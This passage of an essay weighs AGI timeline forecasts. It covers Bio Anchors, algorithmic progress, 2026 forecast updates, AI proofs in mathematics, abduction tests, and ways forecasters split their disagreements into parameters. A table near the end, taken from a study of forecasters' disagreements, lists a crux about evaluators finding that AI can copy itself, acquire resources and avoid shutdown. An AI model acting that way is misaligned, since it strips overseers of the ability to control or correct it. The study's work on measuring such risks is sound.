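The new date therefore supports the frame less than it first appears to. The growth rates are measurements, but the 2.5 percent figure is a judgement that Crox admits is hard to ground in data. His evidence included tests by METR in which late-2024 models did as well on research engineering problems as human experts who had about four hours. The lower requirement also depends little on biology, since it starts from what AI systems could already do. It therefore supports compute-based models in general more than it supports the biological anchors.

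### Where the gains come from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that, for language models, the efficiency gained from better methods depends on the size of the training run, so a threefold yearly gain does not apply equally to runs of every size. They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and looked for the changes responsible.

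First they replaced the modern components of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance. Most replacements increased the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the transformer design itself, made the small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

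They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a more demanding one. Extending the curves to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352. At that scale, a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger network and more text contributes a factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes contribute 2.6. Together these factors multiply to about 3,360. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88 percent of that comes from the transformer and the better rule, both of which help more at larger scale.

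These totals depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest networks in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. A small error in the slope of either curve would change the result considerably. The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, a gap that better data or many small innovations might explain.

If the finding is right, no single number describes algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of developers who train ever larger transformers of one improved design. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM rises 63 percent every year without any new invention, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the yearly gain by that comparison is zero.

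Bio Anchors multiplies computing power by an efficiency factor that grows independently of it. According to these results, much of that growth happened because training runs got larger. The 63 percent figure implies that each tenfold increase in computing power makes the transformer's advantage over the LSTM about 2.2 times as large. The model can therefore give a reasonable date if developers keep scaling up at the usual pace, but a wrong one if they stop. A limit on the size of training runs would probably slow measured algorithmic progress too, so it would delay AGI by more than Cotra's separate rates imply.

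*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the simple multiplication is wrong and considers an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, capability rises only with more compute, so even a sudden, large improvement in algorithms would achieve little until developers had more compute. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because the researchers were scaling up at the time. In that case, researchers restricted to small training runs might find methods that suit those runs.

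A single factor can still be enough for some questions. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how cheaper systems catch up with the largest ones, reports that including scale-dependent progress would not change its results.

Reasoning models cause another difficulty because they work through a problem at length before answering. This takes much more computing power after training, which Bio Anchors doesn't count. One estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite equates the gain from reasoning to that from using about ten times the training compute, or roughly one year of growth at the measured rate. A forecaster can add that factor afterwards but could not have predicted it from Cotra's spreadsheet.

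### Scoring Yudkowsky

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky expected the exact GPT design to level off at about the ability he foresaw for GPT-4. Strictly speaking, this is untested, because nobody has scaled that design up to Cotra's human-sized network. But anyone who relied on it to forecast language models would have greatly underestimated them. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the scaling laws have mostly held.

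He also wrongly doubted that "mixture-of-experts", a way of dividing a network into specialised parts, would succeed. It has since become common in leading models. He had used it as an example of a modest change that could upset Cotra's calculation, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at only about a factor of two.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls Yudkowsky's broader argument, that AGI would come before Cotra's date by one route or another, "basically on the mark" and says deep learning is succeeding quickly. That verdict relies on current forecasts, since AGI hasn't arrived. The argument was fairly safe, because it allowed for almost any route and Cotra gave AGI nearly even odds by 2050. Yudkowsky took more risk when he wrote that if deep learning was still the leading method at the end, the end would have come before 2030. Elsewhere he allowed until about 2040, so AGI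 from deep learning in the 2040s would count against him.

According to the essay, there had also been no break of the kind Yudkowsky expected by early 2026, because reasoning models were a real change but too small to count as a new paradigm. The estimates of algorithmic gains roughly support this, since they put the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold at 2017 scale and the gain from reasoning at about tenfold. But the transformer figure also supports Yudkowsky's doubt that researchers could have matched GPT-2 without the transformer by using twice the computing power. New designs have mattered a great deal, even if none as important as the transformer has appeared since Cotra's forecast.

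### The forecast in November 2026

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues put the central estimates of compute-based models in the 2030s and warned that nobody had independently validated the most influential models. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are now much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. A company with such an AI would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, a stricter standard than the usual definition of AGI.

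The AI Futures Project's model still uses effective compute, but it no longer estimates how much is needed only from the length of tasks AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers, and all three gave similar dates. But the group also calls the idea that training compute is a single number that determines ability "increasingly fraught".

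These forecasts have changed quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found that progress was about 65 percent as fast as in AI 2027, the group's scenario of rapid automation. They later raised the figure to 75 percent. By November, they thought AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later.

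The main new evidence was METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the combined test score of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since. That is 1.9 times the earlier rate, though the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests are. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so Lifland and colleagues conclude that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

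In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November. Like Cotra, they underestimated the pace of progress despite using a model with sensible inputs, and they couldn't say with confidence why. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

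METR also concluded that changes in the growth of training compute did not explain the acceleration. ifeng.com (凤凰网) notes that the public version of METR's report omits the evidence for this conclusion, so outsiders can't check it. If METR is right, Cotra's model could not have predicted the acceleration, because its rate of algorithmic progress doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes. Davidson's model includes that feedback, which is one reason its original forecast put the date about ten years earlier than hers did.

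## Whether today's AI lacks something that more computing power will not supply

Developers change their methods while they scale up, so measured growth rates can't show whether scaling alone would have produced the same abilities. Testing the claim that an idea is missing requires examining what AI systems can and can't do, and what caused each improvement.

### What DeepMind's researchers think is missing

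*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, concedes part of the objection. It describes the current recipe as training a large transformer to predict human-made data, fine-tuning it, and then fixing its parameters. Developers add long reasoning, document retrieval and software tools when the model is in use. The report describes a "relatively broad consensus" that this approach is insufficient for human-level AGI. Researchers are trying to add nearly unlimited working memory, continual learning (learning that continues after training) and reliable decision-making in interactive settings.

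The report cites no survey for this consensus, though nearly all its authors work at a leading laboratory and should know what their colleagues think. They treat these additions as "evolutions" of the current approach, and expect AGI to need some of them. They think "paradigm shifts", such as a completely new architecture or training procedure, would probably come only after the evolutions had stopped producing gains, and they call predicting such shifts and their effects "near impossible".

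A compute-based model can represent steady incremental improvements as algorithmic progress, but not a paradigm shift. The history of AI doesn't clearly show which to expect. Genewein and colleagues attribute past efficiency gains largely to many small changes, whereas Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the gain they could explain to the transformer and one better rule for using computing power.

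Genewein and colleagues also report that the later stages of training, which use artificial tasks and carefully chosen data, have started to use as much computing power as the first stage, or more. Somebody had to invent those stages before anyone could apply computing power to them, so most recent gains came from a new method followed by more computing power.

### Truly new problems

In the 2025 exchange that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen published, he and Demski agreed that language models did poorly on truly new problems. Demski said that a chatbot explained category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, without any flaw he could find, but made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly unusual way. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, one step usually assumed the conclusion. Newer models made the same mistake in ways that were harder to spot. Demski thought they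 did this mainly because training had rewarded them for giving an answer rather than admitting they had none.

Sixteen months later, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on November 20, 2026, and credited it to himself and the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Lean rejects a step that assumes the conclusion, so the proof can't contain the fault Demski described.

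Three other results from the same autumn close different loopholes:

- Chandra and colleagues (October 2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. It got 49 right, for under $3 each on average. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. The model could not have memorised solutions that nobody had published.
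- Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a way to compute the cheapest network connecting a set of points in time proportional to the size of the input, without using randomness. The problem had been open for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".
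- An Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that the answer is no and that the proof, a counterexample, takes five pages.

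A sceptic could still suspect that AI companies announce whichever famous problems turn out to be easy for AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's reply that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for decades. Few people expected it to be solved so soon. A week earlier, the forecast on the site Metaculus was 2035, and in July it was the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date, so they probably expected a solution somewhat earlier than that.

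Even well-informed judgements went out of date within months. In August, Claude made an advance on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". This was a fair description of the result. Anthropic also said that Claude had not resolved the hypothesis, and described the advance as an unintended by-product of Claude's attempt at it.

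The claim that models do poorly on new problems is therefore false for problems that somebody has stated precisely and whose solutions a computer or an expert can check. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Benson-Tilsen expects much the same, that AI will improve wherever feedback is quick and clear. They disagree about how much intellectual work is of this kind, and about whether being good at it is enough to automate AI research.

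### Whether a proof is a new idea

Benson-Tilsen asked for new concepts rather than proofs of hard theorems. But he also doubted that language models could recognise new analogies as well as people do, and Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof is directly relevant to that doubt.

An older argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov proves a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. It counts how many times a function is zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. The new proof imitates this with long chains of an existing construction called a theta lift. According to the statement Mowshowitz quotes, Claude suggested that the chain should have about √X steps for a weighted count of the primes up to X, or a thousand steps when X is a million. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments.

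Benson-Tilsen doubted that AI could carry an idea into a setting where it has no obvious counterpart. But Alpöge did part of this work himself. He says he asked Claude to combine two ideas from a simplified problem and guided it to the right analogous situation before it "far outpaced" him. His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6, about six weeks before the full proof. He also works for the company that makes Claude. His account is good evidence that the model can extend a deep analogy, but weaker evidence that it can find one unaided.

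VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the same division of labour across November's discoveries, with people still setting the agenda and supplying the initial strategies. The network algorithm is at least a partial exception. Its three human authors report "minimal human intellectual intervention" and describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying, though they presumably still chose the problem.

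Nobody knows yet whether the Riemann proof contains concepts that mathematicians will adopt. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", passed 250,000 pages. He expects others to simplify the argument a great deal, and they have started trying to understand it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear Thorne discuss it. The five-page counterexample may be a better early test, because people can read it in an afternoon and see whether the construction helps with anything else.

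Some critics now ask AI for more than proofs. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who writes on AI risk, describes a colleague's claim that AI can't be creative because it has never posed a question on the level of the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. That charge is fair against anyone who would have accepted a proof a month earlier, but not against Benson-Tilsen, who asked for concepts years before, or Zahavy, who published his argument about new principles in January. Still, posing a question of that importance, like inventing general relativity, is more than AGI requires.

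The mathematical results don't refute Zahavy's own claim, because he limits it to the physical sciences. TheoPhysEval doesn't refute it either, because its calculations are well defined, so the physicists had already chosen the principles. VentureBeat's list for November includes a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity, which is closer to what he says a language model can't produce. If the framework's central idea came from the AI and experiments confirmed it, that would be strong evidence against his claim.

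### Working out a hidden cause

Researchers have begun to test AI on abduction, the invention of explanations, using problems smaller than the discovery of general relativity. The results are much less favourable to AI than those in mathematics.

In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) introduce a test called Elenchos. They give a model a formal system, such as the lambda calculus, a minimal language for describing computation, and a second version whose rules they may have changed. The model has to work out which rules, if any, have changed. Leading models often detected a change but struggled to identify it. When several changes interacted, the models frequently found only some. Longer reasoning helped only modestly, though Steiglechner and colleagues call that finding preliminary.

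In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 27 existing sets of problems, and scores varied widely by task. On average, the models chose the better explanation of a short everyday story 84.5 percent of the time, but the right answer to a long detective story only 40.6 percent of the time. When they had to propose a medical diagnosis, they averaged 37.8 percent. These averages include some very small models. GPT-5.6-Luna, one of the larger ones, got 62 percent of the diagnoses right when it answered directly and 66 percent when it wrote out its reasoning.

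One of their tests comes closer to testing Benson-Tilsen's complaint that models don't rebuild an idea when it stops fitting. The model reads evidence about a cyberattack in four to six instalments and names the group responsible after each one. Models rarely changed their first answer. This is a fault only when that answer is wrong, but investigators need to be able to change their minds.

More reasoning didn't reliably help here either. Within each set of problems, longer written reasoning went with lower accuracy, but hard cases probably cause both, so this doesn't show that thinking for longer does harm. Together with the Elenchos result, the finding does suggest that extra computing power at the time of answering helps less with finding hidden causes than with proving theorems. This may be because a prover can test each step and discard the failures, whereas several explanations may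 fit the same evidence.

A third experiment tried to separate reasoning from memory. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two candidate explanations was the reinterpretation, such as Einstein's relativity rather than Lorentz's aether theory. It was right in 87 percent of 60 trials when the researchers left the names in, but only 48 percent, about chance, when they disguised every name. It still identified relativity every time, with or without the names, because the formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

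The researchers invented two of the five cases, so the model can't have read about them, yet its accuracy on those dropped just as sharply, from 83 to 25 percent. The results therefore don't fully fit the obvious explanation, that the model had remembered the history of science and could not repeat the reasoning. Meaningful names seem to help even when there is no history to recall. People would probably also do worse if every quantity in a problem had a meaningless label.

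None of these experiments used the models behind November's proofs. Elenchos is from July. Salimi and colleagues tested none of the strongest systems, and they switched off built-in reasoning, as far as they could, in the tests where evidence arrives in stages. The models tested do have a gap in abduction, but it is uncertain whether the gap remains in the best models, and the record of mathematics in 2026 is a reason not to assume that it does.

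### A model that knows only old physics

Demis Hassabis has proposed a much harder test of original thought. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes his "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) gives another version, in which the knowledge stops at 1901 and the system has to produce Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity and E = mc².

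The 1901 version requires the machine to make more of the leap itself than the 1911 version does. Einstein had the thought of the falling man in 1907 and published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration well before the end of 1911, so a model trained on the physics of 1911 could have read the principle that Zahavy regards as the great leap. It would still have to see that gravity is the curvature of space and time, which Einstein realised in 1912, but much of the remaining work would be the derivation that Zahavy thinks a language model could do.

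Either version would be hard to run, as researchers who train models on historical text have found. According to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), even the largest of these models correctly recall only a modest fraction of events from before their cutoff date. Knowledge of later events also leaks in, for up to 0.1 percent of the events tested under a strict standard and 0.9 percent under a looser one. One such model, GPT-1900, learned to follow instructions by training on answers that a modern language model had written, which can also introduce later ideas.

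A failure might then mean only that the model had too little training text, and a success might mean only that a stray passage gave away the answer. Even a leak of a fraction of a percent could be enough, because the whole of special relativity fits in a few pages.

Benson-Tilsen suggested a smaller experiment of the same kind. Developers would remove every mention of angular momentum, a measure of rotation, from a model's training data and see whether the model could learn to use the concept from a few examples. He later called the example confused because the concept had developed over a long time alongside others, such as the mathematical operation now used to define it, and he couldn't say how much else to delete. He also said he wouldn't be very surprised if a reasoning model passed.

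Hassabis thinks today's systems lack this kind of originality, yet he expects AGI within two to three years. According to 程, he said three to five years at the start of 2026 and five to ten before that.

### Physical skill

LeCun often measures AI against a child or a cat, both of which handle the physical world better than machines that can pass a law exam. Evidence from late 2026 shows that AI has made clear progress towards that standard but still falls well short of it.

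The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), it reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind describes a trial in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success.

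The first result counts against a strong form of LeCun's argument. A system with no usable grasp of space or causes should not be able to operate a body at all, and GPT-6.2 Astra is a general-purpose model that wasn't built for robots. But such models learn from images as well as text, so the result doesn't refute his narrower claim that text alone is inadequate. A simulation also omits much of what makes real objects difficult to handle, and the model still failed in 39 attempts.

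The factory result is more practical and less general. At a 96 percent success rate, a robot that handles a thousand parts in a shift gets about forty wrong, on a job its makers chose and prepared for. A cat learns its way around a new house within days, with nobody defining its tasks. DeepMind made this model specifically for robots, so the gain reflects specialised methods and data as well as computing power. That fits the view that physical skill depends largely on data that developers can collect.

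### Learning on the job and from little data

A person in a new job improves for months, whereas a language model with fixed parameters starts each task with the same abilities, apart from whatever notes or documents it can read. Genewein and colleagues name continual learning among the missing ingredients. Of the abilities critics call missing, it seems the clearest example of one the basic recipe doesn't supply.

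Developers have found partial substitutes. Models can save notes, proofs and software and use them later, and Genewein and colleagues point out that some people already count this as continual learning, even though the parameters never change. Mathematics in autumn 2026 shows how far this can go, because the field accumulated knowledge quickly although each model's parameters stayed fixed while it worked. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on October 6, each solving a well-known open problem. Alpöge and Claude then built on work from that day.

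Stored notes help most when somebody can write down what the model has learned, and less with skills that experts acquire through practice and can't explain. According to Benson-Tilsen, notes also don't change the model's underlying concepts. One commenter on his 2023 essay thought this would hardly matter, because powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly, and an AI that used existing ones skilfully could still improve itself and far surpass people. Benson-Tilsen replied that he didn't think language models used existing concepts skilfully. His reply has become harder to defend since language models began using existing concepts to solve decades-old problems.

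Learning from little data is a separate ability, and more computing power may help with it directly. Demski pointed out that larger models generally learn more from the same amount of data, so some of the inefficiency might be due to model size. In his other example, the BabyLM Challenge, the gains came mainly from better methods. The historical models are an unplanned third test, because they have to learn from whatever text survives from the period. Their poor recall suggests that current methods still need abundant data.

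A model could pass Benson-Tilsen's strictest test on this point and still learn language far less efficiently than people do. If a leading model trains on 30 trillion tokens, a model that used 300 times less data would train on 100 billion, and one that used 3,000 times less would train on 10 billion. Even 10 billion is about a hundred times the number of words a child hears by the age of 13.

### What would change the critics' minds

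Benson-Tilsen did more than most critics to say in advance what would count against his view. A single new concept wouldn't impress him, because even a short script can print thousands of new definitions, a few of which may be useful. He would take notice if AI produced concepts of about the same quality, and at about the same rate, as a human scientist. He later allowed that models might form some partial concepts of their own without changing his view much, and added that even concepts mathematicians liked might not indicate general intelligence. These cautions are reasonable, but together they make it hard to say what he has predicted.

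A commenter offered him a more precise version, that within three years no concept from a language model would be adopted by a substantial share of the people in an existing field, for example more than a tenth. He roughly agreed. Outsiders can measure adoption, but it is slow. If the forecasts of AGI in 2027 or 2028 are right, the results of this test, the best one of whether AI lacks creativity, will come too late to matter.

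| Observation | Whose view it would test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A field widely adopts concepts that AI invented | Benson-Tilsen | Adoption takes years |
| A model matches the best systems with 1,000 times less data | Benson-Tilsen | The small model may have learned from a larger one |
| A model trained on old physics finds relativity | Zahavy | Scarce text, and leaks of later knowledge |
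| A robot learns chores in an unfamiliar home from a few demonstrations | LeCun | Developers may have trained it on similar homes |
| With the method held fixed, larger models get better at finding hidden rule changes | Anyone who says computing power won't supply the missing ability | The largest training runs are too expensive to repeat as an experiment |

Only the last of these separates computing power from method. A laboratory would train models of several sizes in the same way and give each one newly generated puzzles like those in Elenchos. If larger models were steadily better at naming the changed rule, computing power would be supplying the ability, and the trend would indicate roughly how much more was needed. If larger models were better at noticing a change but no better at identifying it, that would be the best evidence so far that the training method lacks something more computing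 power will not supply. Leading laboratories already train series of smaller models to plan their large ones, so they could run a modest version of this experiment.

Sarma and colleagues suggest signs that would appear sooner. They would revise the assumptions behind late forecasts if AI could independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research. Neither would prove that AI is creative, but if Demski is right that AI can speed up research without matching human creativity, either could still bring the date of AGI much closer.

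## What splitting a dispute into parameters achieves when one side rejects the model

Most of the tests that could settle the argument about missing ideas will take years. Meanwhile, forecasters who disagree about AGI often go through a model's parameters one at a time to find where they differ. This works well when both forecasters trust the model, but if one doesn't, they can agree on every number and still disagree widely about when AGI will arrive.

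### How trust in the model enters a forecast

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a compute-based model gives a 70 percent chance of AGI by some year and a rival view gives 10 percent. Someone who isn't sure which to believe can average the two, using a weight *w* for how much they trust the model:

forecast = w × model's figure + (1 − w) × rival's figure

Someone who gives the model a weight of 0.9 forecasts 64 percent, and someone who gives it 0.2 forecasts 22 percent. They may agree about chip prices, algorithmic progress and the compute requirement, which the model's 70 percent already takes into account. The 42-point difference comes entirely from the weight, which isn't one of the model's parameters.

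New evidence about the parameters then changes the two people's forecasts by different amounts. If a better estimate cuts the model's figure to 50 percent, the first person's forecast drops by 18 points and the second's by 4.

| Model's figure | Forecast with a weight of 0.9 | Forecast with a weight of 0.2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 18% | 28 points |
| 70% | 64% | 22% | 42 points |
| 90% | 82% | 26% | 56 points |

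The second person's small response follows from the weight of 0.2, though it can look like stubbornness. The gap can also change without either person changing their mind about the model. For example, correcting Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress made her model's dates earlier, which should have moved people who trusted the model further from sceptics who expected AGI late.

The example assumes that the second person has a rival forecast, but some critics don't offer one. Yudkowsky refused to name a median year, so there is no rival forecast to multiply by the other 0.8.

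### Finding the step that fails

Splitting a forecast into parameters helps people who use the model. Cotra stated her rate of algorithmic progress separately, so others could later measure it and find the error. Alexander and Hobbhahn could each say which settings they would change. A critic who rejects the model can also benefit if its defenders ask which step of the reasoning fails.

One of the authors of AI 2027 tried this after the scenario appeared in 2025, in an argument with a critic who had rerun the code of its timeline model. The author set out four steps:

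1. Forecasting AGI is important.
2. A forecast that includes every significant factor needs intuitive estimates of several parameters.
3. It is still worth making the estimates and publishing them, because this helps the public understand the subject and shows the forecasters' reasoning better than a bare opinion would.
4. People should therefore build and publish such models.

The critic had no objection to publishing models, but thought two assumptions largely fixed the headline date whatever the other inputs were: that the trend in AI's abilities would itself accelerate, and that AI would speed up research. He objected that the authors had left such important assumptions to the appendices. He also thought they had counted some evidence twice, because either assumption alone could explain a recent acceleration in METR's measurements. The author replied that a more rigorous model would have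 taken much longer and probably reached similar conclusions. The critic thought published tests of the two assumptions would have shown otherwise.

A second critic rejected the third step. He doubted that anyone's intuitions about an unprecedented event were reliable enough to support a precise median. He argued that a forecaster who can't say whether the median of some quantity should be 40 or 50 should report the whole range instead of choosing. He still thought some dates were more reasonable than others, and was willing to call a median of 2060 too late. The author agreed that nobody could pin the numbers down, but still valued the model as a framework and as a way to show his reasoning.

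Listing the steps therefore separated two objections that had sounded alike. Rerunning the model with different assumptions can answer much of the first objection but not the second, which is about whether to state a single number at all. The author also said that he sometimes rejected other people's frameworks, such as Epoch AI's GATE, so building models doesn't commit a person to accepting everyone else's.

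### Asking for the missing premise

Benson-Tilsen and Demski took their disagreement apart without a spreadsheet. In the exchange that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen published, he broke the case for early AGI into three claims. AI keeps succeeding at new kinds of task, it may still do much worse on truly novel ones, and current research will soon fix that. He thought the third claim needed a premise that people rarely state, and he suggested three candidates:

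- AI's successes are becoming steadily more creative, and this trend will continue.
- AI doesn't need to be creative to help researchers build a system that is.
- AI is already fully creative.

Demski first argued that GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary school pupil in 2018 and Claude 3 Opus wrote like a graduate student by 2024, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at about the human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that the models learn from what people have written, so progress might well stop there. Demski agreed that this invalidated the argument as he had stated it.

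Demski replaced that argument with better ones. He argued that laboratories had changed their training methods when the old ones stopped producing gains, and that AI could speed up research without being creative, which is Benson-Tilsen's second candidate. He also argued that a model able to draw every conclusion that follows from existing human knowledge would surpass all human experts on many questions, even without creativity. He acknowledged that the models' mistakes in proofs cast doubt on whether they could do this.

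Demski asked for an account of creativity that wouldn't shift as AI improved. Benson-Tilsen partly provided one with his three predictions about language models. By the end, both positions were much clearer, and Demski had dropped a bad argument, but they still disagreed about whether the next few changes in training would be enough.

It is hard to tell how much the discussion changed Demski's forecast. He said at the start that his median depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. It was decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after he talked to Kokotajlo. He gave probabilities of 60, 50 and 30 percent at different points in the exchange. In terms of the earlier formula, he knew both forecasts well but had no stable weight for combining them.

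### How rejection disappears from the numbers

Collecting parameter values from a group can hide the views of people who reject the model. Suppose ten forecasters receive a spreadsheet. Six fill it in and get results between 60 and 80 percent, with an average of 70. The other four leave it blank because they reject the model, though each would have said 10 percent using another method. Including their estimates would lower the average to 46 percent and widen the range from 20 points to 70.

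If everyone must fill in the spreadsheet, someone who thinks computing power is irrelevant can get a late date only by entering an enormous compute requirement. Suppose five people enter 10³⁴ FLOP and a sixth enters 10⁶⁰. The average exponent rises from 34 to 38.3. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, that delays the group's date by nearly eight years because of a requirement that nobody believes. Using the median would avoid the delay, but the result would no longer reflect the sixth person's view.

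A better record would distinguish "unlikely" from "don't know". *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends mathematical methods that do this. It gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. A cautious person can be only one-sixth confident of rolling a star, but the chance could be as high as four-sixths. The lower number measures "belief" and the higher one "plausibility".

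In the earlier illustration, someone who gives the model a weight of 0.2 and has no rival forecast would report a belief of 14 percent (0.2 × 70) in AGI by that year. The plausibility would be 94 percent, because the uncommitted 80 percent might all turn out to favour AGI. A range of 14 to 94 percent is nearly useless as a forecast, but it accurately represents what this person claims to know. Reporting 22 percent instead would attribute to them a rival forecast they never made.

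### An experiment with people who disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the causes of a similar disagreement, about the risk of catastrophe from AI rather than the date of AGI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

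In April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, argued online and in moderated video calls for eight weeks. They had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

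Between the start and the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI, not to the discussions. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups stayed so far apart, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

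The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030. The participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and hour-long forecasts on four. This table shows the median answers to four of the questions. Each median was calculated separately, so the numbers in a row may not be consistent with one another.

| Event | Chance of the event: worried / sceptics | Worried group's risk estimate: if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk estimate: if it happens / if not |
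|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AI solves one of certain famous open mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 43% / 2% | 26% / 20% | 0.5% / 0.1% |

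The first question did the most to bring the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2 percent and a worried participant at 22.9 percent. The 22.7-point gap between them would grow to 30.3 points if evaluators found the dangerous abilities and shrink to 19.2 if they didn't. Allowing for how likely the pair thought each outcome was, the researchers put the expected gap at about 21.5 points. (A plain weighted average gives 21.7.) So they expected one of the best questions found to remove only about 5 percent of the disagreement, and only because the worried participant would lower their estimate if evaluators didn't find the abilities.

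Several questions together might explain more, but the researchers didn't ask how people would respond to combinations of events. There is also a limit to how much a very confident person can expect to change their mind. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance that they will later put it above 1 percent. For the same reason, someone who gives a model almost no weight can't expect to start trusting it.

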